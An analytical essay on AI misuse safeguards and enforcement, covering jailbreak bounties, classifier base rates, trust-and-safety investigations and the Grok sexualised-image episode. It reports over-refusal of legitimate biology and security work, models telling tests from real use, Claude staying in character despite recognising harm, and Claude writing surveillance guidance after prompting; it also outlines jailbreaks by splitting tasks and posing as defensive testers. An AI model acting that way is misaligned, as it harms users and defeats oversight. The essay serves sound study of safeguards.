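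Safeguards against biological misuse are among the strongest. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute found safeguards against other kinds of misuse much easier to bypass, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, so results from biology may not apply to fraud or propaganda. The institute also found open-weight models particularly hard to protect.

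Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could mean that skilled work each attacker previously had to do separately only has to be done once.

The time it takes to get an answer doesn't show how much harm the answer could do. The institute notes that its measure doesn't cover whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. The institute sees strong safeguards as a way to delay dangerous uses while governments and other defenders prepare, but doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse.

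### What happened when Fable 5 was released

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a large "safety margin". Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Before the launch, participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts and spent an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two narrower ones on simple tasks.

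Within days, people reported getting past the restrictions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, concluded that the restrictions had failed. Anthropic disagreed. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the company had examined one researcher's examples and determined that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. When it redeployed the model, Anthropic (2026) said that other models, including weaker ones of its own, could reproduce one reported bypass. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour.

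The two sides were partly using different definitions. Schneier treated any bypass as a failure, whereas Anthropic had tested mainly for broad ones. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale based on how much a breach adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily others can find it. On this scale, a breach that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. The scale is sensible, but Anthropic has an interest in having reported breaches count as minor.

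The safety margin also blocked requests from honest users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI saw nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the model refused about 35%. Some of these refusals were intentional, since Anthropic had decided to block much of the hacking work that defenders also do. Even so, they show that an average over all traffic is a poor guide to a specialist's experience. An overall rate of only 0.05% could still mean that a biologist is refused every day, because most people never ask about viruses or software exploits.

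Anthropic later relaxed the safeguards. The share of tasks on the FrontierBench benchmark that triggered the classifiers fell from 42% to 5% with Claude Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Part of this drop may reflect a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic had begun to let users search source code for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the classifiers caught every example in the company's set of harmful hacking requests. This is reassuring, but a test that a system passes completely can no longer show whether the next version is better. The company still describes jailbreaking as "extremely difficult, though not impossible". When the classifiers flag a request, most versions of the product pass it to an older, weaker model, so an honest user gets a worse answer instead of none.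 The card also reports that the underlying model, tested without those classifiers, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

These hacking classifiers do not cover most fraud. Anthropic lists scams without malware as outside their scope, though it says separate classifiers block some of the activities it lists.

### The base-rate problem

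A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about nearly every exchange it flags, because so few exchanges are malicious. Suppose people have 10 million exchanges with a model every day, and 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 95 malicious exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
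|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Missed or correctly passed | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

The share of flags that are right is:

true flags ÷ all flags = 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) = 0.94%

More than 99% of flags are false. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, since it would add only five true flags. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

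Automatic blocking can still make sense at these rates, because each false flag denies one person one answer and only one exchange in a thousand is affected. Blocking is worthwhile if a malicious exchange does more than about 105 times as much harm as a harmless one does good (10,000 ÷ 95). Help with a nerve agent easily meets that threshold, but help with slightly improving a scam message might not.

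Banning every flagged user would be indefensible, since nearly all of them would be innocent. Having people check the 10,095 flags at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, or a full day's work for 105 reviewers, to find 95 malicious exchanges. Reviewers who see about a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss the real ones.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates as the first check but its errors were independent, about 90 malicious exchanges and 10 harmless ones would stay flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. If it raises the same false alarms as the first check, it removes hardly any of them.

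The same difficulty arises when a company looks for accounts with repeated flags. A user with 100 harmless exchanges a month and a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more flags in a given month. An equally active chemist whose questions set off the classifier 5% of the time would reach three flags in nearly nine months out of ten. Repeated flags are a good reason to look at an account, but the reviewer needs to know what the person does for a living, or at least read the conversations.

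Real figures lead to a similar conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on live traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05%. On 10 million exchanges, that would be 550,000 second checks and 5,000 flags. If only 100 exchanges were malicious, at most 2% of the flags could be right. Nobody knows how many exchanges are malicious, and the number differs by crime. With 10,000 malicious exchanges a day instead of 100, nearly half of the flags in the earlier example would be correct.

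### Where the laboratory differs from real misuse

A success rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, as in Anthropic's machine-written test, ten attempts would succeed 36% of the time and fifty about 90%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time in tests of prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get round safeguards. In real use, a company might notice and ban somebody who kept trying, but that person can open another account. A state agency or a criminal group may also work on the problem for months, whereas paid testers stop when the contest ends.

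The standard of a universal jailbreak suits weapon-making better than fraud. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon involves many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. By contrast, a scammer who gets one usable message in ten attempts has what he needs, and he can judge its quality by reading it.

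Tests of a single model also leave out the other models an offender could use. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that the reported bypass mattered little because other models could do the same thing. By the same reasoning, blocking that request would have prevented little harm. A safeguard does the most good when no easily available model offers the same help. To measure that, researchers would have to follow offenders from one service to another.

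A model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish between the two, which makes testing before release less reliable. This affects tests of refusal training most directly. A separate classifier that only scores text has less opportunity to behave differently, though it may still perform worse on real traffic that doesn't resemble its training examples.

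Finally, these tests begin with a question that researchers have already judged harmful. The people behind "Date Bait" asked for advertising copy and translations, and a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would have had little reason to stop most of those requests. Even perfect scores on Anthropic's questions about weapons would do nothing to stop such a fraud, because the test includes no requests like these.

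## What enforcement records and interviews show about trust and safety teams

A trust and safety team has a better chance of catching a fraud like "Date Bait" because its investigators can look beyond one conversation. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from AI companies' reports on people they have banned. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't describe the people they never caught.

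### How an investigation proceeds

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case from the Central African Republic in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows how most of them work.

Detection can start with a classifier, the company's enforcement staff, another company or public sources. In one case, it started with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic's investigators then reviewed the account of a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French stories every day for a local radio station. Most of the stories looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, but the user had also asked for employment contracts that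 required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and had produced forged government documents.

The next step is attribution, or working out who is behind the activity. Anthropic linked the Bangui user to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner. In another case, about 70 supposedly independent news sites used the same hosting, and investigators traced them to a French advertising agency. A company can ban an account without knowing who is behind it. Anthropic banned a user who was drafting specifications for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon, although it couldn't tell which organisation the user worked for. Attribution mainly helps teams recognise the same people later and decide which authorities to inform.

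Deciding when to ban an account can be difficult. Closing the first account immediately may warn the owners of linked accounts that investigators haven't found yet, but waiting lets the harm continue.

After the ban, the team uses what it learned to improve the safeguards. In the Bangui case, Anthropic built automated detection based on the user's behavior. It also launched new classifiers for explosives and weapons development after several investigations of weapons projects.

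Finally, the company may share its findings with governments, other companies and the public. It decides whether to tell the police separately from whether to ban an account. For example, OpenAI banned an account without reporting it to the police, and the user later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of such investigations, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only those banned accounts for which they had enough detail to match the user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably over-represents people who gave Claude long and varied jobs, compared with those who asked for one malicious script.

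For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity and extracted the techniques it mentioned, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Two thirds of the users (560) used Claude to help develop malware. Only 54 used it for "lateral movement", going from one compromised computer to others in the same network. So most users were preparing attacks with Claude, and far fewer were using it to direct attacks once inside a network.

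Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds together three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply instead:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact

Whether the components are added or multiplied matters when one is missing. Suppose investigators rate each of Anthropic's three components out of 10. A user with obvious criminal intent gets 8, the working malware that Claude helped write gets 9, and the impact gets 0 because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 17 out of 30, so the account still gets attention. The researchers wanted this because they would like to catch people before there is a victim. The disadvantage is that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone with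 no bad intentions who accidentally discovers a dangerous exploit while experimenting can also get a substantial score.

The share of the users scoring as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think the increase suggests that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

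Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers in each half of the year, 335 of them medium risk or higher and 665 low risk. If Anthropic catches 20% of both groups in the first half, it bans 67 higher-risk and 133 low-risk attackers, and the higher-risk share of bans is 33.5%. If in the second half it catches 51% of the higher-risk group, about two and a half times the earlier rate, and still catches 20% of the low-risk group, it bans 171 and 133, and the share rises to 56%.

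Guru and colleagues also found that requests for help with finding accounts on a target's network rose by 8.9% and with automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help with developing malware and other tools fell by 12%. This fits their explanation, since the techniques that became more common usually require an attacker to already be inside the network. But the figures come from the same banned accounts, so a change in detection would affect them too. I expect some of the increase is real, because the models improved so much that year, but we can't tell from these data how much of it is.

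The study is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for. Technical skill and the number of techniques a user tried were only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28 and 0.27, respectively). Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. Users who attempted it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This may be partly because the scoring appears to weight such techniques heavily. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques associated with high scores, so the next study of this kind will probably find a larger share of high-risk users, whatever attackers do.

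### An espionage campaign run through Claude

One user in the study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group, received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did, but it had Claude carry out most of the attack.

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running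 defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and using it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results.

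Refusal training failed here because the individual requests didn't reveal their purpose, which is much the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for phishing emails. But Anthropic could see more than any one copy of Claude could, and it eventually detected the sustained activity. At its peak, the group was making several requests a second, which no human could do by hand. Investigators spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and warning affected organisations. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

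By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 but doesn't say when it began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. Afterwards the company improved its classifiers for hacking and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Security professionals complained that they could check little in the report. Several quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the web addresses and file fingerprints that help other organisations look for the same attackers on their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta had a commercial interest in that argument, just as Anthropic has in appearing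 vigilant. The missing indicators are the more serious complaint, because without them readers must take Anthropic's word for nearly everything. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for many of its cases, but only the company can see the logs of what Claude did.

### Hacking cases from 2026

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says these are its most notable cases and aren't typical of misuse. They can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are, but they show how far some attackers got before or despite enforcement.

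| Attackers | Harm that Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Stole email from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and data on about 200 business customers from a software company |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two university students | Targeted about 50 organisations and stole students' personal data from an education company |
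| French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

The Russian case also suggests a limit to relying on defences outside the model. The group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until none detected it. Email scanners and antivirus programs still work against many attacks, but recognising known malicious files is less useful if an attacker can replace the files automatically. The developer can interrupt this cycle by cutting off the agents, at least until the group moves to another model.

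Anthropic also describes how its safeguards performed when people divided up their work. An Iranian user building malware made ten plainly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The user got further by presenting parts of the work as ordinary web development and spreading them over smaller sessions. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude first refused to produce a report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In both cases, refusals blocked the most obvious requests, and investigators had to deal with what got through.

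A ban can also come too late to matter much. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the intelligence service was already running the system on its own computers with a different AI model. The ban stopped Claude from helping with further programming, but the system kept working.

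### The dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic found a fraud that was nearly impossible to recognise from a single exchange. A Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. According to Anthropic, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, an average of at most about 94 per person.

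Matching and sending messages used up a quota that users paid to refill. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid them to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users could meet somebody real. A small AI model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap.

Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion, which is a legitimate product. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated, but a role-play app might do the same with its users' consent. The fraud was in what the studio told its customers and how it charged them, neither of which appeared in the chats. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Better training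 might therefore have stopped some of the conversations, but it probably would not have stopped the business.

Investigators could connect more of the evidence. The studio's developer documents described a special screen that appeared only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and the back-end software tracked which users had started to suspect they were talking to a bot. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and the other AI companies involved. Most of the accounts had come through reseller networks, which companies often detect from how accounts are opened and used rather than from the conversations themselves.

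### Propagandists who write to their bosses

OpenAI's investigators have often learned most from the paperwork. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes two influence campaigns. The Russian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", operated in Latin America behind a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and that some of its false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

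The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did also use it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The reports to the superior exposed campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to Russia, according to Huo's NPR story *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). People exaggerate in reports to their bosses, so the fact-checks and denials are better evidence of the campaigns' reach than the operators' accounts.

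The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications, according to Antoniuk. The earliest article OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, so the articles had been appearing for well over a year when OpenAI announced the bans. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the drafts and to write pitches to editors and batches of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes or replies.

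In both campaigns, banning the accounts stopped the operators from using them to write with ChatGPT, but left the fake organisation or the editors' contacts in place. The information gained from the accounts was probably more useful than the ban. If ChatGPT had refused to help with the Russian reports, the operators could have written them without it, and OpenAI would have known much less about the campaign. For this kind of misuse, a refusal can prevent little harm and deprive investigators of evidence.

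OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian case, in which accounts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and traced them to a website of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI's models had written the posts but not the website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

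AI companies often rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. OpenAI put "Dark Clark" in category five, the highest rating it had given a campaign it disrupted. Anthropic put the 70 fake news sites in category two because they attracted few real readers despite publishing at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build an audience. That may be true, but most propaganda fails to find an audience anyway, so the low rating doesn't show that the ban prevented anything.

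Google also reports on misuse. In June 2026 it was treating AI-enabled fraud as a problem for the law and internet infrastructure as well as for moderators, according to Developments Today's *Two companies disclosed different kinds of AI abuse*. Earlier that year it published a threat tracker on distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The three companies count and categorise cases differently, so adding up their figures wouldn't give an industry total.

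### What practitioners told researchers

Companies' case reports contain little about the daily work of the people who enforce the rules. Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues held group workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. They ran one six-hour session for each of five fields: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants filled in cards about memorable experiences with generative AI and the changes they expected, discussed how attackers might use it, and wrote short stories about the future. The researchers then looked for common themes in the transcripts and cards.

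Participants in every field thought that generative AI helps both attackers and defenders, but that attackers were benefiting sooner. Child safety experts expected new images to overwhelm fingerprint matching. Scam experts expected an existing arms race to speed up, with both sides using better tools. Election experts thought there was already so much false information that AI might change less than people feared.

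The clearest complaint was about staffing. A child safety expert said that the workload sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated. Another participant worried that once software cheaply removed the crude hate speech, people would be left with coded or ambiguous posts that look harmless on a spreadsheet, and managers might conclude that the company no longer needed those people. A moderator explained that easy cases are also useful because they help teams train newcomers and agree on where the limits are.

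Kelley and colleagues also heard that built-in safeguards can hinder defenders. A model that avoids every topic involving children can't help people protect them. Child safety organisations may therefore turn to open-weight models, which are less secure and which offenders already use. The researchers suggest giving these organisations special access to the better-protected models.

The optimism about defence deserves somewhat less weight because the workshops took place in Google offices, most of the researchers worked for Google, and they asked participants in the last exercise for an optimistic story in which AI reduces harm. Each field had only one group of eight to ten people. The researchers recruited from civil society, universities and industry, so many participants had never worked in a company's trust and safety team, and the study provides little evidence about the teams inside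 AI companies. It also ended before most of the automated attacks described above. The comments on workload are more convincing because the exercises did not prompt them, but they are individual impressions, not staffing figures.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

There is much less evidence about people whom companies ban by mistake. Guru and colleagues treat all 832 bans as correct and don't report how many users appealed. But there are reasons to expect errors. OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees falls into a grey zone between innocent and abusive use. An investigator who can see the whole account will make fewer errors than a classifier, but may still mistake a security researcher or a novelist for an abuser.

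When a criminal uses an API key (the password that lets software use a model) stolen from a company, the activity appears to come from that company. If the AI provider shuts off the key to stop the attack, the company's own product stops working too. Anthropic found that the French-speaking hacktivist had deliberately mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners.

Investigators also have to decide how far to extend a ban. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing a swarm of armed drones, and found that eight had only done ordinary freelance work. The group could continue using those eight if Anthropic banned only the ninth, but banning all nine might cut off someone uninvolved with the drones.

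Appeals can correct some errors, but the number of successful appeals understates the number of errors. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and 50 of the bans are wrong. Half of those 50 people appeal, and reviewers reinstate 20 of them. The company can truthfully report that it reversed 2% of its bans, although 5% were mistaken. People are less likely to appeal if they can easily open another account or don't know what they are supposed to have done. A company has a reason to keep its explanation vague, since an offender could use the details to avoid detection. Some workshop participants expected that more automated moderation would require new ways to appeal.

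### How banned users return

Banned users return through resellers, stolen keys and new accounts under false identities, and hide their location with VPNs. Some switch to another company's model. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold Claude to virologists in countries where Claude isn't available, and the operator was back within days. According to Anthropic, the French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

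Large organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

OpenAI has had similar trouble with a Russian propaganda operation, "Stop News". It exposed the operation in October 2024 and banned more accounts working for it a year later, as OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes. By then the operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI found signs that Politology, the organisation behind the Bangui account, was also connected to "Dark Clark", so Politology had apparently been using both Claude and ChatGPT.

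The value of a ban depends on how quickly the company detects an offender and how long the offender needs to get back. Suppose a scam group works for 30 days before each ban and returns three days after it. The group loses three days out of every 33, or about 9% of its working time. If the company instead detected the group within three days of its return, the group would lose half its working time. It would also lose half if detection still took 30 days but the company made returning hard enough to take 30 days as well.

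A count of banned accounts doesn't measure how long offenders were active before each ban or how soon they came back. It can even rise when enforcement is failing, because a group that returns ten times adds ten bans to the total. Companies could publish both measures so that outsiders could judge whether enforcement was improving, though only for the offenders the companies had recognised.

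## Case study: sexualised images made with Grok on X

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Grok has an account on X, and when users reply to a post with an instruction, that account posts the result publicly. At the end of 2025, people began using it to make images of strangers undressed. Because xAI owned both, it could change the tool or moderate the images on X, whereas an AI company that bans a user generally can't remove what the user has already posted elsewhere.

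### From the launch to the restrictions

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. SpaceDaily reported that instructions as simple as "remove her clothes" worked. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and use rose sharply. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The feature had already been available for two days when Musk posted, so his post probably contributed a good deal to the increase.

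X first responded in early January by warning users. Its Safety account announced that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Warning users made some sense, because a person had typed each instruction and platforms have long punished users for what they post. But the company's own account was publishing the pictures, and the warning covered only illegal ones. According to Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence there, but creating or requesting one became unlawful only on 6 February.

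Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline. Meanwhile, in a post that didn't mention the images, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history.

On 9 January xAI limited image editing to paying users (Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* comments that this "merely turned it into a premium feature". Subscribers could still edit photos of strangers to undress them, although the number of images fell significantly and payment details may make users easier to identify.

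On 14 January X stopped everyone from asking Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating by then. X also said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis afterwards, but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

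### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, beginning on 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of these as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. It then scaled the results up:

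12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

The New York Times used two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Journalists then checked a selection by hand.

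| | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January |
| Who counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Total images | 4.6 million in 11 days | 4.4 million in nine days |
| Estimated sexualised images | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two estimates probably differ because the groups counted different people and used different definitions of a sexualised image. CCDH included ordinary swimwear, and The New York Times meant its figure to be conservative. The size of CCDH's sample explains little of the gap, since chance alone would shift its 65% by less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Even if the AI tool judged every age correctly, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere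 from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total of 3 million images is not a count of victims. It includes pictures that users generated from text alone, which may show nobody real, and any that people made of themselves. The New York Times also judged only the finished images, so it could not establish consent either. Even if only one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't agreed, there would still be 180,000 such images in nine days. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

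Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending in January 2026. CCDH campaigns against online hate and has reason to publicise a large number, so the newspaper's separate estimate is useful. X and xAI could publish a better figure than either, since they have the prompts and the original photos. They did not respond to The New York Times's request for comment.

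### How much stayed online

On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget. They included a "before-school selfie" that someone had used Grok to turn into a picture of the girl in a bikini. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 such images were still up on X about a week or more after Grok's account posted them. CCDH also found that some images remained available at their direct web addresses after the posts had disappeared.

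The other 71% had come down, so somebody was removing them. The figure doesn't show whether they came down within an hour or after ten days, which greatly affects how many people saw and copied them.

### Why a built-in safeguard suited this case

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing context is weak here, because a user who wants to undress a stranger has to supply the photo and say what to do with it. Grok couldn't check whether the person had consented, but a rule against undressing anyone in an uploaded photo would make that check unnecessary. The rule would also be narrower than a ban on all nudity, because users could still generate nude images of imaginary adults. Honest users would lose fairly little, mainly jokes like Musk's bikini picture.

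False alarms were also less of a problem than usual, because around half of the images from Grok's account were sexualised. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of sexualised images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 41% of the images are sexualised, which is The New York Times's figure, the classifier would flag about 390 sexualised images and 30 others in every 1,000, so 93% of the flagged images would be sexualised.

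A classifier that looked only for sexualised images of children would do much worse. About five in every 1,000 images were of this kind, so at the same error rates it would flag about five images correctly and 50 wrongly. A broad rule against sexualising any real person would have been easier to apply and would also have stopped many of the pictures of children.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, offers some reasons why xAI had no effective safeguard at the start. The Washington Post reported, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and none of its three reports mentioned Grok. In one, X acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but judged the risk under control and rated it low. X may have believed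 this about ordinary uploads, but it had not assessed a tool that made new images.

Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites a March 2026 Le Monde article reporting that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Bier's post shows that the company was pleased with its traffic that week, but it doesn't show that anyone delayed the restrictions to keep traffic high.

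### Changing the tool or removing the pictures

Moderators would have faced about 420,000 images a day from Grok's account. At 30 seconds each, checking them all would take about 3,500 hours, or a day's work for some 440 people. A large platform could hire that many, or have software check most of the images, but this would do little for the people in the pictures if it happened after publication. The average number of images online at any time is:

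images online = images posted per day × average days before removal

The New York Times's estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had removed them after 24 hours on average, about 200,000 would have been online at any moment during the surge. The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* describes X's promise to Ofcom in May 2026 to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average. That speed is reasonable for ordinary moderation but far too slow when images are being produced at this rate.

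Punishing users would also have been slow. X would have had to decide which requests were illegal in which countries, and find the person behind each account. Banning a user might deter others, but the image that user had requested would already have been public.

The restriction of 14 January, by contrast, applied to every user of Grok's account at once, but it came 16 days after the launch. Each day of delay during the surge added 200,000 images, so most of the harm on X came before the design fix. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 16 days went on engineering and how much on deciding to act. The novelty wearing off may also explain some of the later decline.

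X had another option that most platforms lack. Every picture passed through one account that X controlled, so the company could have held each one until a classifier had checked it. This check would have been both moderation and a built-in safeguard, so the usual argument about which team should do the work would hardly have mattered.

The case is much better evidence that such a tool needs safeguards at launch than that everything can be left to designers. The new restriction did not help people whose pictures were already on X, who still needed moderators to find the posts and remove the image files.

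### Images that kept appearing

The January restriction applied to Grok's account on X, while users of the separate Grok app and website could still generate sexual content in private. Private images reach fewer people, at least at first, but researchers can't count them, and neither of the two estimates includes them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the activity stopped and how much became private.

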